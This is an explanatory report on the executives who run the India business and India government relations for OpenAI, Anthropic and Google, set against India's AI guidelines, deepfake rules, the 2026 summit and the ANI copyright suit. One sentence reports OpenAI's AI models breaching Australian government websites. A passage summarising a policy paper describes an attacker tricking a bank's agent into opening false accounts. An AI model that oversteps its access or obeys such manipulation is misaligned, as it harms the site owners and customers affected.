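# Who runs the India offices and India policy of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

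## The posts, India's AI rules and the 2026 summit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its research arm, Google DeepMind. Each employs an executive to run its Indian business and people to deal with the Indian government on AI. At the start of 2026 the government held that India did not need a general AI law, but by October its technology minister was promising one. The table shows who holds the main posts as of early December 2026, with a date for each title.

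| Lab | Business head | Policy head | Research head in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prabhjeet Singh, managing director (named June 2026, to start in September) | Unconfirmed since Pragya Misra announced her move to business development on 17 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Irina Ghose, managing director (named January 2026) | Amlan Mohanty (2026) | Unconfirmed |
| Google | Preeti Lobana, country manager (named December 2024) | Unconfirmed | Manish Gupta, Google DeepMind (title as of 2025) |

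"Unconfirmed" means that the post may be vacant, may not exist, or may be held by someone whose name is not public. Google's two titles are the oldest in the table, so they are the weakest evidence of who holds those posts today.

### What the jobs are, and why India matters

A country managing director is responsible for revenue, partnerships and staff in one country, and sometimes for relations with regulators. OpenAI hired Singh for this role from the ride-hailing company Uber. *OpenAI Hires Uber's Prabhjeet Singh as India MD* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, lists regulatory engagement, growth and partnerships among his duties. He reports to Kiran Mani, OpenAI's managing director for Asia Pacific.

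A policy head deals with ministries, responds to their consultations and argues the company's case for or against a rule. Companies call this work public policy, global affairs, government affairs or external affairs. In practice it can be very close to sales. In October 2026 Misra was OpenAI's head of public policy and strategy for India, according to Rediff's *OpenAI India Head On How AI Is Moving Beyond Experiments* (2026). Her examples in that article were commercial: the car marketplace Cars24 using AI to retain customers, and a healthcare company building its customer-management software with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Five weeks later she took over business development for India and South Asia. Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026) instead gave her previous title as head of strategy and global affairs.

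A research head manages scientists and engineers and usually reports to the company's research organisation rather than its country business. They may advise officials on technical questions but do not normally speak for the company on legislation.

India attracts the labs first for its number of users. In June, Constantin (2026) called India OpenAI's second-largest market in *OpenAI hires Uber's India chief as its first managing director*. In November, Misra called it "ChatGPT's largest country". Neither gave a figure, and the two descriptions may measure different things, since a country can lead in users and trail in revenue. India's developers and business customers also attract the labs. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), OpenAI's applications chief described work on Hindi voices and an effort to win over Indian developers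 and enterprises.

The Indian government is a possible customer for foreign AI labs, a competitor of sorts and their regulator. Its IndiaAI Mission funds computing power, models, skills and safety work. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government press office summary dated 15 February, reports that the mission had brought more than 38,000 AI chips into a subsidised national facility, with a target of 100,000. The government also supports Indian-made models and wants to build AI into its public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the UPI payment network. A foreign lab could supply some of this, but officials may prefer sovereign AI, meaning capacity that does not depend on decisions taken abroad.

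### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The main policy text is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. MeitY had set up a drafting committee that July under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Amlan Mohanty, now at Anthropic, was a member. The committee had to review existing Indian law, study what other countries were doing and consider public comments.

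It adapted seven principles, which it called sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India:

- Trust is the foundation: without it, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
- People first: humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
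- Fairness and equity: developers should design and test systems to avoid discrimination, especially against marginalised groups.
- Accountability: responsibility should follow from a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
- Understandable by design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, to the extent technically feasible.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should withstand shocks and detect anomalies, and should use resources sparingly.

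In line with the third principle, the committee advised India to govern the uses of AI through each sector's regulators, and not to regulate the underlying technology. It told regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". It asked companies to obey existing law, adopt voluntary frameworks, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain.

The committee argued against a general AI law because laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many AI harms and should be enforced first. Where those laws leave gaps, it said, parliament could amend them one at a time. Voluntary commitments could cover newer risks without burdening a young industry, and the government could make some of them mandatory later. The committee limited this conclusion to "this stage" and "the current assessment of risks", and its action plan listed new laws for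 emerging risks and capabilities as a long-term step.

The government acknowledges in its summary that enforcement is the scheme's weak point. Voluntary frameworks have no legal force, and nobody has settled how liability divides between a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it. The committee proposed graded liability but did not draft the rule.

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. It also asked the government to give enough resources to the AI Safety Institute, which already existed under the IndiaAI Mission and does research, drafts standards and tests systems.

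The first two bodies were formed in April 2026. The coordinating group became the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). MeitY announced the expert committee on 13 April, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). The ministry's secretary, its senior civil servant, chairs the committee. Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, are members. The other seats go to three industry associations: Nasscom for software, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware. None of the three labs has a seat, so they can influence the committee only through those associations or through direct contact with officials. The committee briefs AIGEG on risks, gaps in existing rules and regulation abroad, and AIGEG and the ministries make the decisions.

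### From voluntary measures to a promised law

The position that India could do without a general law lasted less than a year.

- On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that existing laws and sector regulators could carry the framework and that it saw no need yet for a single law.
- In April 2026 unnamed senior officials expected AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework, as Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. It would cover every company offering AI tools in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots.
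- In July S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, took up the case in public. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported his view that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that India might need dedicated legislation. Two weeks later, in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he pointed to the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, which now regulates access to certain frontier models.
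- On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) gives its themes as safety, deepfakes and skills. He wanted a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical tools alongside legislation, and expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks.
- On 23 October he went further and said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that calls for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).
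- On 6 December the paper was still missing, four weeks after it was due. MeitY put the delay down to developments in advanced AI models, as reported in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper set this against worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), which also records the December statement to parliament, treats the October speech as a change in the government's position. It is, although the Guidelines had left room for it by tying the committee's advice to the risks as they stood in 2025. Vaishnaw claims those risks have grown. The timetable has changed most, because within twelve months the government took up a step that the action plan had listed as long-term.

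The content is still almost entirely undecided. Vaishnaw named banking, manufacturing and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also wanted human oversight to cover AI systems and their uses, and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. The April officials spoke of boundaries that products must not overstep and of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. These ideas could lead to a light law on deepfakes or a licensing regime for frontier models, and the companies' policy staff cannot yet know which to prepare for.

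### The rules that already bind

The strictest duties now in force concern online content. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the Information Technology Rules of 2021 to cover "synthetically generated information", which includes deepfakes. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) summarises the amendments. They took effect on 20 February, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* (2026), so companies had ten days to adapt.

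The rules apply to intermediaries, the legal term for services that carry or host other people's material. An intermediary must remove unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order. The earlier limit was 36 hours, and ThePrint noted that the draft of the new rules had kept it. The final text is milder than the draft on one point, because it concentrates on material that misrepresents a person or event in a way likely to deceive, while the draft covered anything a computer had created or altered.

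Permitted synthetic material must carry a clear label and traceable metadata. Before publishing an upload, large social media platforms must also ask users whether it is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules* (2026). Platforms now have two hours instead of 24 to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation. The junior minister Jitin Prasada confirmed the main duties to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 6 August, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

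These rules affect Google most directly because it owns YouTube. It is less clear how far they apply to chatbots. Intermediaries must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from generating unlawful synthetic material, which seems to cover anyone who offers an image or voice generator. But a model that writes its own answers is not clearly an intermediary carrying someone else's content, and the drafting committee asked the government to update how the law classifies such services.

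The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to all three companies because it covers foreign companies that serve people in India. Under the Act, companies usually need consent to process personal data. It exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which matters to anyone who trains models on web pages. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025, and most company duties take effect in May 2027. The Act has no general requirement to store data in India, but it lets the government restrict transfers to particular countries. This gives customers one reason to ask for data residency, the storage of their data on Indian servers.

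Payment for training data is only a proposal so far. The drafting committee thought copyright law might need amending to allow large-scale training while still protecting rights holders. In December 2025 a committee of the commerce ministry's industry department published a more specific plan. AI developers would get an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rights holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue as royalties to a central collecting body. Nasscom dissented and asked for an exception for text and data mining. The plan would give the labs legal certainty, but they would not set the royalties, and it cannot bind anyone until the Copyright Act is amended.

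### The India AI Impact Summit

The new content rules took effect during the India AI Impact Summit, which the government hosted in New Delhi. The main programme ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, and the exhibition stayed open until 21 February. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first in a developing country. India organised it around "people, planet and progress", with working groups on subjects including skills, science, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. Its stated aim was to spread the benefits of AI beyond the few countries and companies that lead in it.

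Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a voluntary text on access, skills, trustworthy AI and research cooperation. Support was broader than at the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign.

The declaration was for states and international bodies, so no lab signed it. Companies had a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which they voluntarily promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages and local settings. All three labs appear to have joined. Neither promise limits what a company may build or release, and the text includes no way to enforce them.

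The main criticism was that safety had become less prominent. The Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its title and dealt mostly with severe risks from advanced models. In New Delhi, safety was one of seven themes, and investment and deployment got far more attention. Defenders of the change answered that most countries have had little access to the technology so far, and that this is the more pressing problem for them.

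## OpenAI: Prabhjeet Singh, Pragya Misra and the company's position

Prabhjeet Singh has run OpenAI's Indian business since August 2026. Pragya Misra led its dealings with the Indian government until November, when she moved to a commercial job. OpenAI has not publicly named her successor.

| Person | Post | Before OpenAI | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhjeet Singh | Managing director, India (since August 2026) | President, Uber India and South Asia | Kiran Mani |
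| Kiran Mani | Managing director, Asia Pacific (named March 2026, to start in June) | Chief executive of JioStar's digital business | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer |
| Pragya Misra | Head of business development, India and South Asia (announced 17 November 2026) | Director of public affairs, Truecaller | Unconfirmed |
| Rishi Jaitly | Senior adviser (reported June 2026, present status unconfirmed) | Head of Twitter in India | Unconfirmed |

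### How the team grew

In April 2024 OpenAI hired Pragya Misra, its first employee in India, to lead public policy and partnerships. India was in the middle of a general election, and the next government would decide how to regulate AI. *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) described the appointment as part of the company's efforts "to push for favorable rules". Misra came from Truecaller, a Swedish company that identifies unknown callers, and had earlier led a WhatsApp campaign against misinformation in 2018.

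Misra divided her time between India and San Francisco. *With India OpenAI's second-largest market, Pragya Misra leads* (Priya, 2025) reports that she passed Indian developers' complaints about cost and language to the product teams. Developers pay for language models by the token, a fragment of a word, and text in Indian scripts usually breaks into more tokens than English does, so the same request costs more. Priya credits this feedback with "significant model optimisations", but the profile is admiring throughout.

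In November 2025 Misra became head of strategy and global affairs for India. In her announcement, quoted in exchange4media's *Pragya Misra promoted to Head of Strategy & Global Affairs, India* (2025), she described one long-term strategy "across product, policy, partnerships, and ecosystem development", so her job already combined policy and business a year before she left policy. In her November 2026 post, reported by Rediff, she described government engagement as part of the early work of setting up the company. Her new job is to build partnerships with businesses that want to use AI.

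OpenAI appointed its senior business executives in 2026. In March it named Mani to run Asia Pacific from Singapore, Business Today reported. He had spent more than 13 years at Google and then run JioHotstar, a streaming service that was already one of OpenAI's Indian partners.

Singh's appointment followed in June. He joined Uber in August 2015 as head of strategy and became president for India and South Asia in June 2020, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI poaches Uber India's chief to run its biggest market*. Before Uber, he was an associate partner at McKinsey. At OpenAI he runs operations and the consumer and enterprise businesses, and deals with regulators.

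Singh started before September, the month given in June reports. On 26 August, exchange4media's *Prabhjeet Singh joins OpenAI as Managing Director for India* (2026) quoted his LinkedIn post: "Last week, I joined OpenAI to lead the India business." He had already spent a week with the team in San Francisco, so he probably started in mid-August.

Sources disagree on when OpenAI opened its New Delhi office. The Next Web gives August 2025, while The Pioneer's *Meta India Head Sandhya Devanathan to Join OpenAI as APAC Vice President* (2026) gives November 2025. November is more likely, because OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would open the office later that year, and The Next Web may have mistaken the announcement for the opening. By October 2026 the company also had offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru, as Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer of applications, told Business Standard.

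Jaitly's role is the least documented. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had brought him in to help shape how it engages with the Indian government on AI policy. The report gave no dates, and he may no longer be advising the company.

### Who deals with the government now

OpenAI may also have lost Sanghyun Lee, who joined in April 2026 after six years at Google to lead public policy across Asia Pacific, including India. On 9 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026) reported his departure, citing one unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment, and the reasons are unclear. That month, OpenAI also apologised because its AI models had breached Australian government websites.

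If the report is right, the company's regional and Indian policy heads both left or prepared to leave their posts within six weeks. In that period, the Indian government was promising a consultation paper on an AI law.

Singh is now the most senior person at OpenAI in India whose stated duties include dealing with regulators. In August OpenAI hired Sandhya Devanathan from Meta to run South East Asia and Australia, and The Pioneer lists regulatory engagement among her duties too. Both report to Mani. OpenAI seems to want the people responsible for growth to share responsibility for relations with regulators. This gives officials access to someone with authority over the business, but that person also has sales targets that the rules under discussion could affect.

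The company has also sought a lawyer for policy work. Its undated advert, *Associate General Counsel, India*, describes a post in Delhi or Mumbai for someone with at least 12 years' experience. The lawyer would analyse Indian AI law, develop positions on pending legislation and plan regulatory strategy with the Global Affairs team. They would report to the head of legal for Asia Pacific, outside Singh's line of management. Whether anyone holds the post is unconfirmed.

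### What they have said about regulation, access and data

Singh and Misra have said little in public about whether India should pass a general AI law. In his first statement in the job, Singh wrote that "India should help build" the future of AI and that products made there should influence how people use AI elsewhere. According to Priya, Misra said in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to contribute to the IndiaAI Mission by working with developers, academics, civil society and policymakers, but supporting this funding programme does not commit the company to a view on regulation.

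Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken about regulation more directly, but not about India's current plans. Phartiyal recalled in 2024 that Altman had called for more regulation. Altman had also said that the models of the time did not need big regulatory changes, but that later ones soon would. In India in 2023, he urged governments to build AI into services such as health care. All these remarks predate the India AI Governance Guidelines. They suggest that Altman would accept some rules for advanced models, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would say about the law that technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw has promised.

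In 2023 Altman doubted that India could build large models, but when he met Vaishnaw in February 2025 he said that "India should be one of the leaders of the AI revolution".

Access and price come up much more often. When Misra took on her wider role in 2025, she spoke of making OpenAI's most advanced models "accessible and affordable". In October 2026 Raji and a colleague gave Business Standard some details. OpenAI launched Go, its cheaper subscription, in India before other countries. Raji said that advertising could help pay for the free version and that the company was considering a distinct version of its products for India, with more emphasis on voice, Android phones and working over unreliable connections. It plans to extend voice to India's major languages, starting with the most widely used, but how quickly depends on how much training data is available.

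Misra addressed data residency in October, a month before she left her policy role. She said OpenAI offers Indian businesses data storage in India and local inference, which means running the model on servers there. These businesses can also get its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to Rediff. Raji added that business customers who connect their software to OpenAI's models can have OpenAI retain none of their data.

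Indian law does not generally require local storage, so these offers mainly address customers' concerns. They would also leave OpenAI with less to change if the government restricted data transfers abroad.

### OpenAI for India and the word "sovereign"

Apart from the voluntary commitments that companies made at the India AI Impact Summit, OpenAI's main contribution there was a business programme. On 18 February 2026 it launched OpenAI for India, with the Tata Group as its first partner. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing OpenAI for India*, set out the plan:

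- Data centres: OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). It will start with 100 megawatts of capacity, which could grow to 1 gigawatt. The agreement belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's global data centre programme.
- Use inside Tata: the group plans to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees. TCS also intends to standardise software development on Codex.
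- Training: TCS will be the first organisation outside the United States to take part in OpenAI Certifications, which teach practical AI skills for work.
- Education: OpenAI promised more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences to institutions including the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi.

Tata is therefore both a supplier to OpenAI and potentially one of its largest customers. The company gave no date for the first 100 megawatts or for the expansion. Misra said in October that local inference was already available, but OpenAI could have been running it on servers rented from other companies in India rather than on Tata's new capacity.

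OpenAI presents the programme as a way to build "sovereign AI capabilities". In practice, its most advanced models would run in India, respond faster and meet data-residency and security requirements, including those for government work. OpenAI also promises "long-term domestic capability", which the data centres and the training could provide. An Indian ministry could keep its data in the country, but OpenAI would still own the models and decide which to offer and on what terms, and the US government could restrict them.

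Indian policymakers had reason to worry about this in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic's most powerful models suspended for users outside the United States. The Next Web reported that the order set off a debate in India about sovereignty and led to proposals for a $5 billion-a-year fund for domestic AI. It interpreted Singh's appointment, at most a few weeks later, as a sign that OpenAI takes seriously the risk of "being seen as a foreign dependency".

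The company answers that criticism by arguing that it is investing in India as well as selling there. Altman said at the launch that OpenAI would build AI "with India, for India, and in India", and pointed to infrastructure, skills and local partnerships. These investments could bring benefits, especially to customers who cannot send data abroad. But an order that bars a company from serving foreign users could apply wherever its servers are, so a data centre in India offers little protection. For an official whose main worry is losing access, a weaker model that India controls may be safer than a stronger one that OpenAI hosts locally.

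### The ANI copyright case

OpenAI has taken its clearest position on Indian law in court. Asian News International (ANI), a large news agency, became the first Indian media organisation to sue the company when it filed a case in the Delhi High Court in 2024. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) divides the suit into two claims: that OpenAI trained its models on ANI's news without a licence, and that ChatGPT reproduced ANI's material in its answers. ANI also complained that ChatGPT had invented statements and attributed them to the agency, according to Chambers, a legal directory. ANI asked the court to stop OpenAI from storing or using its work and to block ChatGPT's access to its published articles.

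OpenAI made four main arguments in its defence:

- Copyright protects the way a writer expresses something, not the facts, and news consists mostly of facts.
- ChatGPT normally writes new text. Word-for-word copying is rare, and the company has safeguards against it, as RawLaw, a legal news site, summarised the argument.
- Training transforms the material and counts as research, so it comes under "fair dealing", the set of permitted uses in section 52 of the Copyright Act.
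- Indian courts have no jurisdiction, because OpenAI trained its models abroad and its servers are abroad.

Associations of digital news publishers, book publishers and music companies applied to intervene over OpenAI's use of data because the result could bind them too. According to the law firm CMS, Flux Labs, an Indian AI startup, supported OpenAI and argued that extracting patterns from a text, but not its expression, should not count as infringement.

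In an interim ruling on 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal rejected the argument about jurisdiction. He reasoned that storage abroad was only the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the works from India, and that a company should not escape Indian law by choosing where to put its final server. The intellectual property firm BananaIP notes that he also refused to separate training from output, because the disputed answers came from the trained model and appeared in India.

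OpenAI won on everything else, at least provisionally. The judge found that training came within fair dealing, and that the answers ChatGPT writes from retrieved articles were not substantially similar to ANI's originals. Srivastava reported in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* that ANI had not shown that the model memorised and repeated its work. The judge added that an injunction would harm the public, including millions of Indians who use ChatGPT for free, and would hold back Indian developers of language models.

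He also thought that developers could not afford to train a model if they needed licences from many sources. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasts this with the government committee's proposal for a compulsory licence with royalties. The two positions overlap somewhat, since the committee wanted a single blanket licence partly to spare developers many separate negotiations, but they differ on whether rights holders should be paid at all.

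The ruling gives OpenAI limited security because it decided only whether to restrain the company while the main suit continues. It also depended partly on ANI's evidence, so a publisher with clear examples of copied articles might do better. LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* calls the ruling a "narrow escape".

ANI appealed to a bench of two judges, who asked OpenAI for a response on 15 September. The agency argues that Indian law permits only a closed list of uses, while some other countries have a broader "fair use" doctrine. It also argues that private use "including research" cannot cover commercial copying on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

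ANI also points out that OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for news, and asks why it needs those licences if the use is already lawful, as Srivastava reported in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. This is a good argument, but the agreements do not prove that the law requires payment, because a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit or to get easier access. The agreements do weaken the claim that paying publishers is impractical.

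On 21 November OpenAI challenged the part of the July ruling that it had lost. It asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI could defeat the training claim even if the judges reject its fair dealing defence. Parliament would then need to word any royalty scheme to cover models trained abroad. OpenAI's agreement with Tata is consistent with this argument, because the company can run models in India while training them elsewhere. The court listed the appeals for 5 December 2026, and the outcome of that hearing is unconfirmed.

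## Anthropic: Irina Ghose, Amlan Mohanty and the company's position

Irina Ghose has run Anthropic's Indian business since early 2026, and Amlan Mohanty has led its dealings with the Indian government since April. Mohanty's appointment is more unusual because he led the writing of the government's AI guidelines.

| Person | Post | Responsible for | Before Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irina Ghose | Managing director, India (named January 2026) | The Indian business and the Bengaluru office | Managing director, Microsoft India |
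| Amlan Mohanty | Head of policy and external affairs, India (named April 2026) | Relations with government, industry and civil society | Independent lawyer and policy researcher; earlier at Google |
| Rajat Pandit | Head of applied AI, India (named 13 August 2026) | Helping Indian companies move from trials of Claude to regular use | AI infrastructure executive |

### How the team grew

Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would open an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo. The company said India already ranked second to the United States in consumer use of Claude, and that Indian users relied on it unusually heavily for programming.

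In January 2026 the company appointed Ghose, who had spent 24 years at Microsoft. As head of Microsoft India, she had promoted AI to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government bodies. Capacity's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office to build strong AI partnerships* (2026) reports that the Bengaluru office opened on 16 February, the first day of the India AI Impact Summit. Anthropic said its annualised revenue in India had doubled since October, but gave no figure.

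Anthropic then appointed Mohanty in April, according to CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026). In his LinkedIn post, quoted in Telecom Live's *Anthropic appoints Amlan Mohanty to lead India policy, external affairs*, he said he wanted to "build trusted partnerships with government, industry and civil society". Pandit joined in August to work with business customers. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, put India's share of Anthropic's customer base at 5.8% in 2025, so India matters more to the company for its users and growth than for the current size of its business there.

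Anthropic has not published whom the three report to. Ghose's manager is most likely Chris Ciauri, the managing director for international business, who spoke for the company when it hired her. Mohanty's is most likely Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, whose department would normally include Mohanty's job. Neither reporting line is confirmed.

### Mohanty's case for voluntary measures

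Mohanty has published far more about Indian AI regulation than Ghose, Singh or Misra. He wrote all of it before he joined Anthropic, so it does not commit the company to his views. He wrote an early paper with Shatakratu Sahu (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which drew on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars.

In April 2025 Mohanty argued for voluntary measures in *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*. He defined self-regulation narrowly, as commitments that companies make freely, that no court can enforce, and that carry no civil or criminal penalty if broken. He thought this suited a fast-changing industry because companies know their own systems best and can adjust a voluntary code quickly. He also thought it would let regulators concentrate on high-risk uses and give them evidence about where they need binding rules.

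He wrote that self-regulation would probably fail unless companies gained something by taking part. The government could require companies to adopt a code before they bid for public contracts, receive IndiaAI Mission grants or enter a regulatory sandbox. These incentives could work, but they fit poorly with his definition, because a company that depends on public contracts is not really free to refuse a code that the contracts require.

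Mohanty also wanted the government to start the process and help draft the codes, partly so that a few dominant companies could not control them. Companies would publish transparency reports, seek outside certification and undergo voluntary audits where feasible. Many of the civil society experts he interviewed considered self-regulation self-serving and wanted binding rules alongside it.

He accepted that voluntary measures have limits, and wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "will likely require binding rules". But he thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might not need regulation yet, because the risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. That is an awkward position for someone who now represents Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of very advanced AI. The paper is 20 months old, and he may have changed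 his mind.

### His report on AI agents

Mohanty's next paper on the companies' duties, *Governing AI Agents* (2026), came out in March, a month before his appointment. It deals with AI systems that act for a user, for example by making payments or changing software. He argued that such systems need new safeguards because one early mistake can spread through a long chain of actions.

He gave the example of a bank that uses three agents. An attacker tricks the first, which checks new customers, into opening accounts with false credentials. The second relies on those checks and approves loans, and the third sends the money abroad before anyone notices. One weakness could harm the customers' data, the bank's systems and relations between two countries.

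Mohanty called liability the most contested question. Frontier model developers told him that responsibility should lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the company that deploys the agent. They said they often cannot see what their customers do with a model. Deployers replied that developers design the safeguards and decide how customers may use an agent. Mohanty did not take a side, but proposed that agents keep a linked record of every step so that a regulator could trace a failure to its source. His interviewees included staff from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the developer he now works for.

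Mohanty recommended that frontier labs and major deployers make voluntary commitments on agents, such as telling users when an agent is involved and letting people approve high-stakes actions. One researcher told him that such promises rest on "trust me bro" rhetoric. He still considered them the most practical option while the technology was changing fast, but he wanted policymakers to consider independent verification of the labs' claims. This position goes somewhat further than his 2025 paper.

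He also wanted users to have a legal right to move the information an AI agent has stored about them to another provider. The labs could lose customers under such a binding rule because it would make leaving easier.

### From the drafting committee to a lab

Anthropic hired Mohanty five months after MeitY released the Guidelines. He had also worked on public policy for Google from 2018 to 2022. His career raises the familiar conflict-of-interest question of whether someone who helps write an industry's rules should go to work soon afterwards for a company those rules cover.

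There is little reason to think the prospect of a job made Mohanty gentler on the industry as a drafter. He had argued for voluntary measures in print before MeitY set up the committee, and a MeitY report had recommended voluntary commitments that January. He was also one of several committee members, who included senior officials.

The other concern is that Anthropic gains knowledge and contacts that its competitors and critics lack, even if Mohanty behaved entirely properly. He knows which alternatives the committee considered and which officials supported them, and that knowledge has become more valuable since the government began to reconsider its position.

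Some of the committee's members had industry ties. They included Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, according to Mondaq. Mohanty disclosed in his April 2025 paper that he consulted for organisations that could benefit from its findings, and referred readers to a fuller statement on his website.

There appears to be no published criticism of Mohanty's move to Anthropic, and no reply from him or the company. There is also no evidence of wrongdoing. It is unclear whether a waiting period applied to outside members of the committee, or whether he stays out of any discussions with the government about the Guidelines.

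### What Ghose says about trust, skills, languages and data

Ghose speaks mainly about how businesses can use AI. When Anthropic announced her appointment, she said that Indian organisations were reaching a stage "where trust, safety, and long-term impact matter as much as innovation". She was describing what customers want and did not say what the law should require.

In September she said at the Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference, that employers put more value on curiosity, judgment and problem-solving as AI takes over routine work (Business Standard, *India key to Anthropic's global strategy and AI playbooks*, 2026). This is reasonable advice for people who keep their jobs, but it does not address how many routine jobs will remain in India's large IT services industry.

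Ghose has said that technology should create value across India's "diverse languages and communities". Anthropic has gathered better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. It says its models have improved but acknowledges that AI models still work better in English. It is building tests with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project of how well models handle local tasks in fields such as farming and law. It intends to publish the tests, which would let others check its progress.

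Ghose described data residency as an existing industry requirement. She added that companies need to build security, privacy and governance into their AI systems. She neither called for a data-residency law nor opposed one.

Some of her customers already face such rules. The Reserve Bank of India requires payment companies to store payment data only in India, as Lakshmi T notes. Anthropic lets customers run Claude on servers in India through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic rents this capacity and owns no data centres in India.

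### What Amodei said at the summit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the summit on 19 February. He said India would play a "central role" in shaping both the benefits and the risks of AI, according to Business Today (2026). He thought Indian work in education, digital infrastructure and regional languages could set standards for other developing countries. He also called for shared policymaking and for cooperation on safety and job losses, as summarised in Business Today's *Dario Amodei On Why India Matters Most In The AI Era* (2026).

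He said Anthropic would like to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, as it does with public AI safety institutes elsewhere. He also said it would share statistics on how AI affects work, as part of the New Delhi commitments.

In a June interview, Amodei called the event itself "extremely disorganised", The Wire reported. The interviewer had asked why he and Sam Altman did not hold hands on stage. Members of the opposition Congress party circulated the clip.

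### Binding rules in the United States, cooperation in India

Anthropic asks more of US lawmakers. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) went further, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

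Anthropic has apparently not asked India for the same power. When it announced its Indian office, Amodei spoke of "building frameworks for responsible governance", a phrase vague enough to cover many policies. One plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic is an American company, so American rules can apply to its models before anyone in India uses them. Another is that a foreign company had little to gain from demanding a general AI law before the Indian government wanted one.

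Anthropic has more reason to state a position now that the Indian government plans a law. If it applies the position it takes in the US consistently, it should accept that India could also block an unsafe model, under similar safeguards. It could start from Mohanty's view that some extreme risks need binding rules.

### The June export-control order

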